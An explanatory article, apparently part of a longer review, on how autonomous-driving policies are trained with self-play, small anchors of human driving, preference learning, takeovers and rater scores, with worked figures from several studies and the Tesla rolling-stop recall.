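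Without those extra terms, policies trained by self-play can develop their own driving rules. Nobody crashes as long as every copy drives on the same side of the road, whether left or right. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Such a policy could score perfectly when driving with copies of itself but still be dangerous around people. *SPACeR* (2025), another self-play project, describes this drift away from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to putting such policies on real roads.

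### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) encountered several of these problems in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They hope to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city's streets, with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their reward largely followed Gigaflow's. A simulated car earned points for reaching waypoints, staying near the middle of its lane, pointing along the road and keeping moving. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light and harsh acceleration or braking.

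The collision penalty was −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second was twice that for one at a standstill. Each simulated driver was given a random *C* between 0 and 1, which made some drivers careful and others reckless. Towards the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a *C* below 0.1, whereas only 19% of random pairs would include one. The other driver's carefulness made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver cannot always prevent a crash alone.

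For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every driver to the most careful values. They then watched recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84% probably occurred because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, while the training reward did not. In the other 16%, the car exploited a loophole. The simulator represented each light as a coloured line across the incoming lane only, so the car could use the oncoming lane to drive round the end of the line without losing points. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores well under the written reward while defeating its purpose. An additional penalty for driving through the junction on red would close this loophole. The loophole does not always lead to the exploit, since Gigaflow rarely ran red lights even though its lights and reward were very similar, as far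 as Sisask and colleagues can tell.

The stop-sign violations had a different cause. The Tartu map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Give-way signs are far more common there, so Sisask and colleagues set no penalty for driving over these lines. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

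The policy had learned to avoid other cars without learning who should go first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a line in front of it. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters, contrary to the rule, and hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. Two copies of the policy can share a junction this way because each will brake if the other keeps coming. A human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and might not brake in time. Even two copies might wait for each other indefinitely. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, and both braked and stayed stopped.

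The reward also didn't cover giving way to pedestrians, and the policy gave way inconsistently. When a simulated pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 trials. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of trials it drove across in front.

These results should not count too heavily against self-play in general. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one better at completing routes scored 29 out of 100 on the main CARLA benchmark, against 93 for Gigaflow. Some good habits emerged without any reward aimed at them. In 128 trials that began in the wrong lane for a turn, the car failed to change lanes in time only once. However, all the training assumed perfect perception, so the policy never practised with occlusion and had no reason to learn to slow for a gap between parked cars.

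More rewards could correct some of this, and Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian. For other norms, they don't know what reward to write. For example, they have not yet found a general way for software to determine whether a car gave way at a line, although a person watching can usually tell. Recordings of human driving can get around this problem because they contain the behaviour without anyone having to define it.

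### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human driving might be enough. Their method has two steps.

First, they train a small network by behavioural cloning on a sample of Waymo's public recordings, using only the path of the recording car, which an expert drove. This network is the anchor, and it does not change afterwards. The sample contains half an hour of driving, cut into 200 scenes of nine seconds each, and the network trained on it drove poorly. Among simulated road users that replayed recorded human movements, it reached its destination without incident only 37% of the time.

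Second, they train a new policy from scratch by self-play. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A further term keeps the policy close to the anchor. The training software minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

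where *L*RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training, *o* is what the car currently perceives, and λ is 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*KL, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose that, behind the school queue, the anchor gives slowing gently a probability of 0.60, holding speed 0.35 and speeding up 0.05. A policy with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the same actions has a divergence of about 0.03. One that has learned to hurry, with 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, has a divergence of about 1.65, so its penalty is nearly 60 times as large. Because of the order of the two networks in the formula, the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for an action the anchor often takes approaches zero, but is much milder when the policy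 adds an action the anchor seldom takes. The policy can therefore learn new manoeuvres as long as it keeps the human ones available.

Ordinary cloning compares the policy with people only on the recorded trips, whereas here the software compares it with the anchor in every situation the policy reaches. Some of those situations will be unlike anything in the half hour of recordings, and the anchor's preferences there may be bad, but the penalties for crashing can outweigh them. Among replayed human traffic, the finished policy with the half-hour anchor completed 97% of its drives without incident, against 37% for the anchor itself. One plausible explanation is that the anchor matters most where the reward favours neither option, for instance between two workable conventions, and even a weak influence is enough to settle the choice. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully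 understand how the correction works.

Each policy practised for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The whole process took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then had the policy drive one car in each of 10,000 scenes it had not trained on, while all other road users replayed their recorded movements. They compared it with a version of SMART, a leading imitation method, that its developers had refined by letting it drive in simulation. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each problem.

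| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
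| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Self-play with half an hour of human driving data had a third of the at-fault collision rate of self-play alone, and less than half the rate of imitation trained on 52 days of data. Adding more human data made little further difference to the at-fault rate.

The remaining collisions were also less severe. In self-play, about 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions (23.3%) changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the anchor, about one of the 62 at-fault collisions was that severe.

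Much of the difference lies in haste. Drives averaged 3.8 seconds without the anchor and 6.4 seconds with it. The reward for arriving shrinks by 1% every tenth of a second, so it is worth about 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. The policy trained by self-play alone drove through narrow gaps, while the anchored policy kept longer following distances and more often let others go first. The anchored policy learned this courtesy from half an hour of an expert's driving, without a reward for it.

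### How far the result reaches

The "30 minutes of human data" does not include all the recordings the method used. Self-play also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, about 125 hours' worth. With the same half-hour anchor but only ten scenes to practise in, the at-fault rate was 14% instead of 0.7%. The method therefore still needs recordings of many places and situations, even though it needs very few examples of how people drive.

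The anchor also made the car leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The off-road and at-fault collision rates add up to 2.1%, against 2.7% for self-play alone, a much smaller improvement than the headline figure. In addition, a collision counts as the car's fault only if the other vehicle is in front of it and the car is moving towards that vehicle, so a policy that cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind is not at fault. The count of all collisions, which rose with the ten-minute anchor, includes such cases, but it also includes crashes that no driver could have prevented.

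The larger problem is that replayed humans do not react. A replayed driver will not brake for a car that pulls out, wave it through or take advantage of its hesitation. The test therefore measures how well a policy stays out of people's way, which is only part of sharing a road with them. A policy can also adapt to traffic that does not react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed humans, the at-fault rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, lower than any figure in the table, but those policies did worse than the self-play policies when driving among copies of themselves.

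The advantage over imitation also nearly disappears in difficult traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other people's paths most often. The half-hour policy was at fault in 2.6% of runs and SMART in 2.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Self-play alone did worse, at 4.9%. They write that the half-hour policy keeps the same lead in these scenes, but their figures don't support this for the comparison with SMART. They suspect that such encounters are too rare in the training scenes for the policy to get enough practice, and they leave open whether any of these results would carry over to real roads.

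In these tests, SMART behaved most like the recorded drivers, but it was not the policy that crashed least. It scored 0.755 on Waymo's benchmark for realistic simulated behaviour, compared with 0.725 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for self-play alone.

### Fine-tuning or parallel training

Cornelisse and colleagues start with simulated practice and use human data to restrain it. Developers who already have a large imitation policy often start with that policy instead and improve it with rewards.

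In *RAD*, a project involving the Chinese driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added rewards and simulated practice to human data to train an end-to-end driving system. They first trained the system to imitate 2,000 hours of expert driving. They then picked 4,305 dense-traffic clips with a high risk of collision and turned each into a photorealistic simulation using Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from millions of small coloured blobs so that a computer can render it from new positions. They used 3,968 of these simulations for practice and the other 337 for testing.

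During practice, they alternated between reward steps and imitation steps and varied the proportion.

| Reward steps to imitation steps | Collision ratio | Average distance from the human's path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| Reward only | 0.143 | 0.345 |

The best mixture had fewer collisions than either component alone. Its collision ratio of 0.089 means about 30 collisions in the 337 test scenes, against 77 for imitation only. The 4-to-1 and 8-to-1 mixtures differed by only a dozen scenes, so the exact proportion may not apply generally. The result is also limited because the traffic in these scenes only replayed recordings.

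The reward alone was not enough, because a collision penalty comes after the event and does not indicate whether the car should have braked or steered. Gao and colleagues therefore added guidance that raised the probability of braking when the collision was ahead, accelerating when it was behind, and steering away from obstacles at the side. Without this guidance, the collision ratio was 0.249, slightly worse than with imitation alone.

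Their reward also penalised the car for straying too far from the expert's path or heading, and the simulation ended when it did. This kept the car within the area the simulator could render well. It also means that a policy could lose points for swinging much wider round the school queue than the recorded driver had.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to training a single network on both imitation and reward, because the reward may pull it away from what the driver did. They argue that fine-tuning can leave the policy worse than it was at the start, and that a policy built on an imitator inherits the imitator's limits. Their system, PaIR-Drive, trains two branches in parallel. One learns to reproduce the human's path, and the other learns to adjust that path, for example by moving left or slowing down, using a reward from a simulator. On the road there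 is no human path to adjust, so the second branch adjusts the first one's plan, and a third network estimates the rewards and selects the final plan.

They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, with the score

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Here *NC* stands for avoiding collisions and *DAC* for staying on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. The weighted average covers progress (*EP*), time to collision (*TTC*) and comfort (*C*). The imitation policy scored 84.0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 87.9, and parallel training raised it to 89.7. Comfort fell from 100 to 93.1 with parallel training, but this lowered the overall score by only about one point because comfort has a small weight in the formula.

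That 1.8-point advantage may come from PaIR-Drive's third network, which chooses among its plans, rather than from the parallel design. When Lian and colleagues added such a network to a different imitation policy, without the reward branch, it raised the score by 2.1 points. A fair comparison would give the fine-tuned policy the same kind of network. The parallel design does have a practical advantage, because developers can attach the reward branch to a new imitation policy without retraining it.

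Lian and colleagues also applied the reward branch directly to human driving. The recordings in NAVSIM include a driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. In the scenes where the humans scored worst, adjusting their paths raised the score for staying in lane from 46.2 to 66.5 and the score for obeying traffic lights from 70.4 to 77.5.

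## How do human ratings, comparisons and corrections train a driving policy?

Engineers can infer a reward function from people's judgements instead of writing one by hand. In the basic form of preference learning, they ask people to choose between two examples of driving, then search for a reward function that would explain the choices.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each option a reward *r* and gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

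$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 100 raters watch two recordings of a car passing a cyclist and 80 prefer the slower pass, the odds are 4 to 1. The gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 4, or about 1.39. If only 60 prefer the slower pass, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular reward marks the point at which driving becomes acceptable. The difference also depends on how many people preferred an option, not on how much it mattered to them. For example, 80 raters who slightly prefer the quicker pass because it looks smoother outvote 20 who noticed the cyclist wobble.

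Nobody can collect 100 verdicts on every possible manoeuvre, so engineers train a network to predict them. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained one for a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their network takes measurements from each moment of a clip, such as the robot's progress and its distance from obstacles, and outputs a reward for that moment. The rewards add up to a total for the clip, with later moments counting for less. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the totals for two clips into the probability that a person would choose the first.

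Training minimises −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the network assigns to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the network is undecided (*P* = 0.5) and 0.22 when *P* is 0.8. The loss has the same form as in behavioural cloning, with a rater's verdict in place of a driver's action.

The finished network then serves as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Nayak and colleagues added its output to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal safely:

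$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{human}}$$

The policy practises in the simulator and learns to raise its total score. One weakness is that raters judge whole clips, and many ways of dividing the credit among a clip's moments would explain a judgement equally well. If a rater prefers the slower pass, the network still has to infer whether the rater preferred it for its speed, the extra half metre of room or the gentle return to the lane.

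### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts with a policy that can already drive and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, give the loss for one comparison as

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

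where *a*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred path, *a*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, π is the policy in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The reward for a path is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the path has become since training began.

At the start, the policy and its reference copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the formula gives each way of passing the cyclist a 50% chance of being preferred. If training doubles the probability of the slower pass and halves that of the faster one, the bracket becomes ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. With β = 1, the formula now gives the slower pass an 80% chance, which matches the 80 out of 100 raters who preferred it, so training changes the policy no further. With β = 0.1, the value that Shang and colleagues used, the same change gives only 53%, so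 training keeps moving the policy away from the reference.

### Preferences without people

Nothing in the DPO formula requires a person to have made the comparison, and in *DriveDPO* no person did. Shang and colleagues relied on the NAVSIM score, the same formula that Lian and colleagues used to test PaIR-Drive. Their policy chooses among 8,192 fixed paths, which they made by grouping recorded human trajectories. For each scene in training, the software did the following:

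1. It drew 1,024 paths from the current policy.
2. It took as the preferred path the one with the best combination of NAVSIM score and closeness to the human driver's path.
3. It took as the rejected path the one closest to the human's among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3 out of 1.

The rejected path therefore looks human but is unsafe. For example, it might follow the driver's line past the school queue almost exactly but clip a wing mirror. An imitation loss would hardly penalise such a path. DPO raised the policy's NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. Using the worst path as the rejected one raised it only to 89.3, so the choice of rejected path accounted for more than half of the gain.

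Shang and colleagues used the same scoring rule to choose the preference pairs and to score the test, so the result mainly shows that DPO can train a policy to follow a rule. It is not evidence that people would prefer the driving. On Bench2Drive, a separate closed-loop benchmark, the final system completed 30.6% of routes successfully, against 30.0% for the best of the four systems they compared it with. Two of those four had much better comfort scores.

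*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EMPlan, a system that uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each path instead of comparisons between pairs. Training makes desirable paths more likely than they were under a frozen reference policy and undesirable ones less likely. Labelling paths individually could suit human feedback well, because a passenger who complains about a ride has not experienced an alternative to it.

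But the labels in EMPlan come from a formula too. An automatic evaluator gave each candidate path a reward based on NAVSIM's measures, plus a small term for similarity to the human driver. Among the quarter of paths closest to the driver's own, those with a reward above −0.6 were labelled desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable. The paths in between supplied a baseline. Fine-tuning raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6, but it also trained the policy directly on the evaluator's reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not report a run with only that direct training, so how much the preference labels contributed is unknown.

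### Preferences from takeovers

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a project involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The researchers first tried having annotators label driving styles by hand, but found this too slow. They turned to takeovers, the moments when a driver takes control from the software. They sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find situations where driving style matters, such as when a car could overtake by using the oncoming lane. Software then picked out the key moments, and inspectors checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of driving that the researchers call aggressive.

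For each situation, the policy proposed eight paths, and each path's reward was its closeness to the one in the aggressive clip. Training made the paths that came closer than the average of the eight more likely. The reward contains no ratings, although the paper's title refers to human feedback. People's takeovers helped determine which demonstrations were selected, and the method then rewarded the policy for imitating them.

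Finally, five professional annotators compared the policy's paths before and after training on 199 clips, without knowing which path was which. Li and colleagues had picked these clips because the original policy clearly departed from the desired style. The annotators judged that the new policy's path fit the style at least as well as the original's in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a policy trained on the same clips by ordinary supervised learning.

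Annotators judged which path better matched the aggressive style, not which was safer. In one published example, the original policy stays behind some vulnerable road users near a parked vehicle, while the retrained policy goes round them through the oncoming lane, which Li and colleagues describe as more efficient. They also report a high NAVSIM score of 94.0, but apparently for a version without the aggressive fine-tuning, so the score isn't evidence that the retrained policy was safe. The style judgements also don't show whether passengers want to be driven this way.

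### Scoring alternative paths in rare situations

Waymo has collected human ratings of driving paths. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 driving segments chosen because they show rare events, such as cyclists losing control, pedestrians emerging from behind obstacles and animals on the road. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the driving, and people then rejected about 70% of what remained as too ordinary.

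In each segment, a labeller finds the critical moment, when the event has become visible and the car has just begun to respond. A prediction network generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. A trained rater picks three of these, at least one of which must be good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10. Every path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, but may deduct more when a path has several faults.

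The Rater Feedback Score then measures how well a policy's plan matches the paths that raters liked. Around each rated path, at three seconds and at five seconds, there is a rectangle within which a plan earns that path's full score. For a car moving at 11 metres per second (about 25 miles per hour) or faster, the rectangle extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres ahead and behind at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. It shrinks at lower speeds, down to half that size. Outside the rectangle, the score falls steeply:

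$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right)}$$

Here *s* is the rater's score, the Δs are the plan's distances from the rated path along the road and across it, and the τs are the limits of the rectangle. The software takes the best result among the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises the average to 4 if it is lower.

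Suppose a car approaches the school at 30 miles per hour and plans to brake gently to 15. After three seconds it will be about 9 metres behind where it would have been at a steady 30, and after five seconds about 22 metres behind. If the human driver did not slow down, a test that measures distance from the recorded path would penalise this plan heavily. Under the Rater Feedback Score, the plan can earn a full 10 if one of the three rated paths slows in the same way and the rater approved of it. But if all three rated paths stay at 30, the careful plan gets a 4, the same score as a plan that drives into the parked cars.

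Xu and colleagues compared distance errors with rater scores across 19 systems submitted by outside teams and found only a mild correlation. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had one of the highest rater scores but a larger distance error than many.

A team can also use the rater score as a reward. Poutine did this and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reward should match the measure that matters. But the two systems also differed in their training data and prompts, and HMVLM scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reward.

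Some features of the score could work against caution. At 25 miles per hour, a plan can pass 80 centimetres closer to a child than the best path does and still earn full marks. Taken literally, the deductions also give a path with one safety fault 8 points, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Raters can also skip ahead in the recording to see what everyone else did next. If no child came out from between the parked cars, slowing down in case one did may look like unnecessary braking, even though it was sensible given what the car could perceive at the time.

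### What a takeover shows, and what its timing hides

A takeover differs from a rating as evidence because the person steps in while the car is driving and demonstrates something better. It shows that this person, at that moment, preferred their own action to what the car was about to do.

A supervisor's takeover does not establish when the mistake happened. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 metres in the second that a supervisor might need to react. The steering at the moment of the takeover may have been fine, and the error may have been the speed the policy chose three seconds earlier. A nervous supervisor may also step in before anything has gone wrong, and then nobody finds out whether the car would have handled the situation safely.

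A simple way to learn from takeovers is to copy the person's actions in the situations where they had control, which is a version of DAgger. But a good supervisor steps in early, so the recording again lacks the dangerous situations that would have followed. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill the gap with predictions:

1. The policy proposes an action, and software predicts where the car would go if it repeated that action for the next second, in ten steps.
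2. The person sees the predicted path on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.
3. The software stores what the person did, for ordinary cloning.
4. It also creates a comparison for the current situation and for each of the next few predicted situations. In all of them, it marks the person's action as better than the policy's.
5. Training combines the cloning loss with a preference loss much like that of DPO, but without a reference policy.

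One correction becomes several comparisons, most of them about situations that never occurred. For example, if a person steers left because the car is drifting towards a parked van, the policy also learns to prefer steering left when the car is 10 or 20 centimetres closer to the van.

The method assumes that the same correction would still be right a moment later, which becomes less plausible the further ahead it looks. A slight turn of the wheel might be enough now, but a car that is nearly touching the van needs to brake. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that captures the trade-off:

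$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

The left side is how much worse the policy π<sub>n</sub> performs than the human π<sub>h</sub>, where *J* is total reward instead of cost. On the right, ε is the remaining training error, δ<sub>pref</sub> measures how wrong the assumed corrections are, and δ<sub>dist</sub> measures how far the situations in the comparisons differ from those the policy gets into. Looking further ahead reduces δ<sub>dist</sub> but increases δ<sub>pref</sub>. In the driving simulator, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

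With a real person supervising, the policy reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, and the person had control for 2,900 of those steps. The best of the other methods succeeded in 46% of drives and needed 4,900 steps of human control. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination, which shows how severely covariate shift can affect driving.

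To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues replaced the person with a trained program that took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% without the predicted comparisons and 4% without the cloning loss. These figures depend on a supervisor that applies the same criteria consistently and never tires. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert always knows the best correction, and that they tested only in simulation.

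### Can engineers rely on raters?

A rater who watches a clip bears none of the risk of a wrong verdict, and the clip may not convey how hard the car braked or how close the cyclist seemed. Drivers who take over on real roads share the danger, which is a reason to give their corrections more weight. However, people in a car may also be in a hurry, and the cyclist cannot take over. A rater could be better placed to represent the cyclist's interests, if instructed to do so.

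Raters also disagree, and driving research often leaves unclear how much. Xu and colleagues do not report how closely two raters' scores matched for the same path. Li and colleagues averaged their five annotators' verdicts, and list subjective and inconsistent labels among their method's limits. Nayak and colleagues come a little closer to measuring disagreement. Three annotators compared paths without knowing which policy had produced them, and their rates of choosing a given policy typically varied by about four to eight percentage points. This suggests similar overall preferences, but annotators can have similar rates and still disagree about many individual pairs.

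The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as chance. If 60 raters want the car to wait behind a cyclist and 40 want it to pass, the fitted reward slightly favours waiting. The reward would be the same whether the raters found the choice difficult or fell into two groups with firm, incompatible standards. More ratings would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle which group was right.

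Raters may also reward smoothness, which is easy to notice, over precautions, whose benefits are seldom obvious. Nayak and colleagues tried asking for reasons. In 350 comparisons of the off-road robot's paths, people chose the better path and ticked their reasons from options such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The researchers then trained the reward network to predict the reasons as well as the choice. In a separate variation, labelled "steadying" in the table, they penalised the network for assigning very large rewards or rewards that jumped from one moment to the next. For two weights λ of the human reward, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal safely and how often the blind annotators chose its path.

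| Reward network trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Chosen, λ = 0.1 | Chosen, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Comparisons with steadying | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Comparisons, reasons and steadying | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

Comparisons with reasons clearly worked better than comparisons alone. But steadying the reward did at least as well on most of these measures and required no extra work from anyone. Using both kept the robot furthest from obstacles, which somewhat supports the idea that reasons can draw attention to safety. The experiment was small, though, and used fixed obstacles instead of traffic.

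Others would rather replace the raters with automated checks. In *LaViPlan*, Oh (2025) argues that learning from human feedback needs a lot of labour and several additional networks, and cites the concern that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. A fixed rule takes little work to apply, gives the same answer every time, and won't favour a collision just because the approach was smooth.

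Yet a reward can be easy to verify without measuring good driving. Oh fine-tuned a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text, to plan paths through roadworks. The reward depended on how close the planned path was to the recorded one and whether the answer was correctly formatted. The average error on straighter roads fell from 4.5% of the image size under supervised training to 3.6%. But the reward did not check the model's written description of the scene, and the share of descriptions that contradicted the human-written ones rose from 30% to 33%. It also did not check whether the recorded driver had passed the roadworks safely. A computer can check for collisions by applying a rule directly to the simulated result, but Sisask and colleagues could not find a general rule for giving way, so a person's verdict may still be the better source of reward there, even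 if the next person would disagree.

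## Which human driving habits should a machine copy?

Drivers break traffic rules so often that recordings of ordinary driving are full of violations. The National SAFE KIDS Campaign, a US child-safety organisation, observed more than 25,000 vehicles at stop signs in school zones and residential areas across the country for its 2003 survey *Stop Sign Violations Put Child Pedestrians at Risk*. About 45% did not stop completely, and 7% did not even slow down. An earlier survey by the campaign found that about two thirds of drivers were speeding in school zones in the half hour before and after school. Coughenour and colleagues filmed four people using marked crosswalks in Las Vegas for *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians* (2020), and only 28% of 461 cars gave way.

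These surveys are too old or too local to show how often drivers in general give way today. But a policy that perfectly imitated those Las Vegas drivers would give way about 28% of the time, and by the standard of behavioural cloning that would be a success.

### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of owners a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, which needs a supervising driver despite the name. It included a "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists what had to be true first:

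- The owner had switched the function on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- The car had a good enough view on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Otherwise the car stopped fully. So the behaviour was a human convention that Tesla's engineers had deliberately written into the software, in a more careful form than many drivers practise, and not a bad habit that a network had picked up from recordings.

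Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall all 53,822 cars with the software through an update that disabled the function. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been "no safety issues" because the car only slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022).

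Stopping at a junction that really is empty protects nobody, so Musk had a point, but the software could establish only that it had *detected* nobody. At 5.6 miles per hour a car covers 2.5 metres every second, and a full stop gives the sensors another chance to detect someone before the car enters the junction. It also shows pedestrians that the car is going to wait. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence either way, since the fleet was small, the owners were supervising, and the recall report does not give the number of rolling stops.

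Rolling through stop signs became a problem again, this time in training, when Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network. While livestreaming a drive with a test version in August 2023, Musk said that hardly any drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs, and that Tesla had to look for extra examples of full stops to satisfy the regulator. His claim seems to conflict with the 2003 survey, in which more than half of drivers stopped. The difference may arise partly because an observer on the pavement can mistake a near-stop for a full stop, when a car's speed log would show that the car was still moving.

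### Selecting the demonstrations

The simplest way to filter human driving is to choose the drivers. Waymo trained its large planning models on driving by its own safety drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues took their half hour of human driving from an expert. Tesla's recordings come from its customers, so it has to choose among clips instead. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson describes human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, who graded videos of customers' driving. Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do, and Tesla trained the network on those clips.

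Musk has also said that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training (Teslarati, *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*). That is probably more because driving is repetitive than because people drive badly.

Developers can also keep everything and give good examples more weight. If a fraction *p* of recorded drivers stop fully, and each of those recordings counts *w* times, the share of full stops that the network learns from becomes

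$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.05, a weight of 19 raises the share to one half, so the car would still learn to roll through half of all stop signs. Reaching 99% takes a weight of about 1,900. At that weight, a few recordings dominate the training, and their other peculiarities also strongly influence what the car learns.

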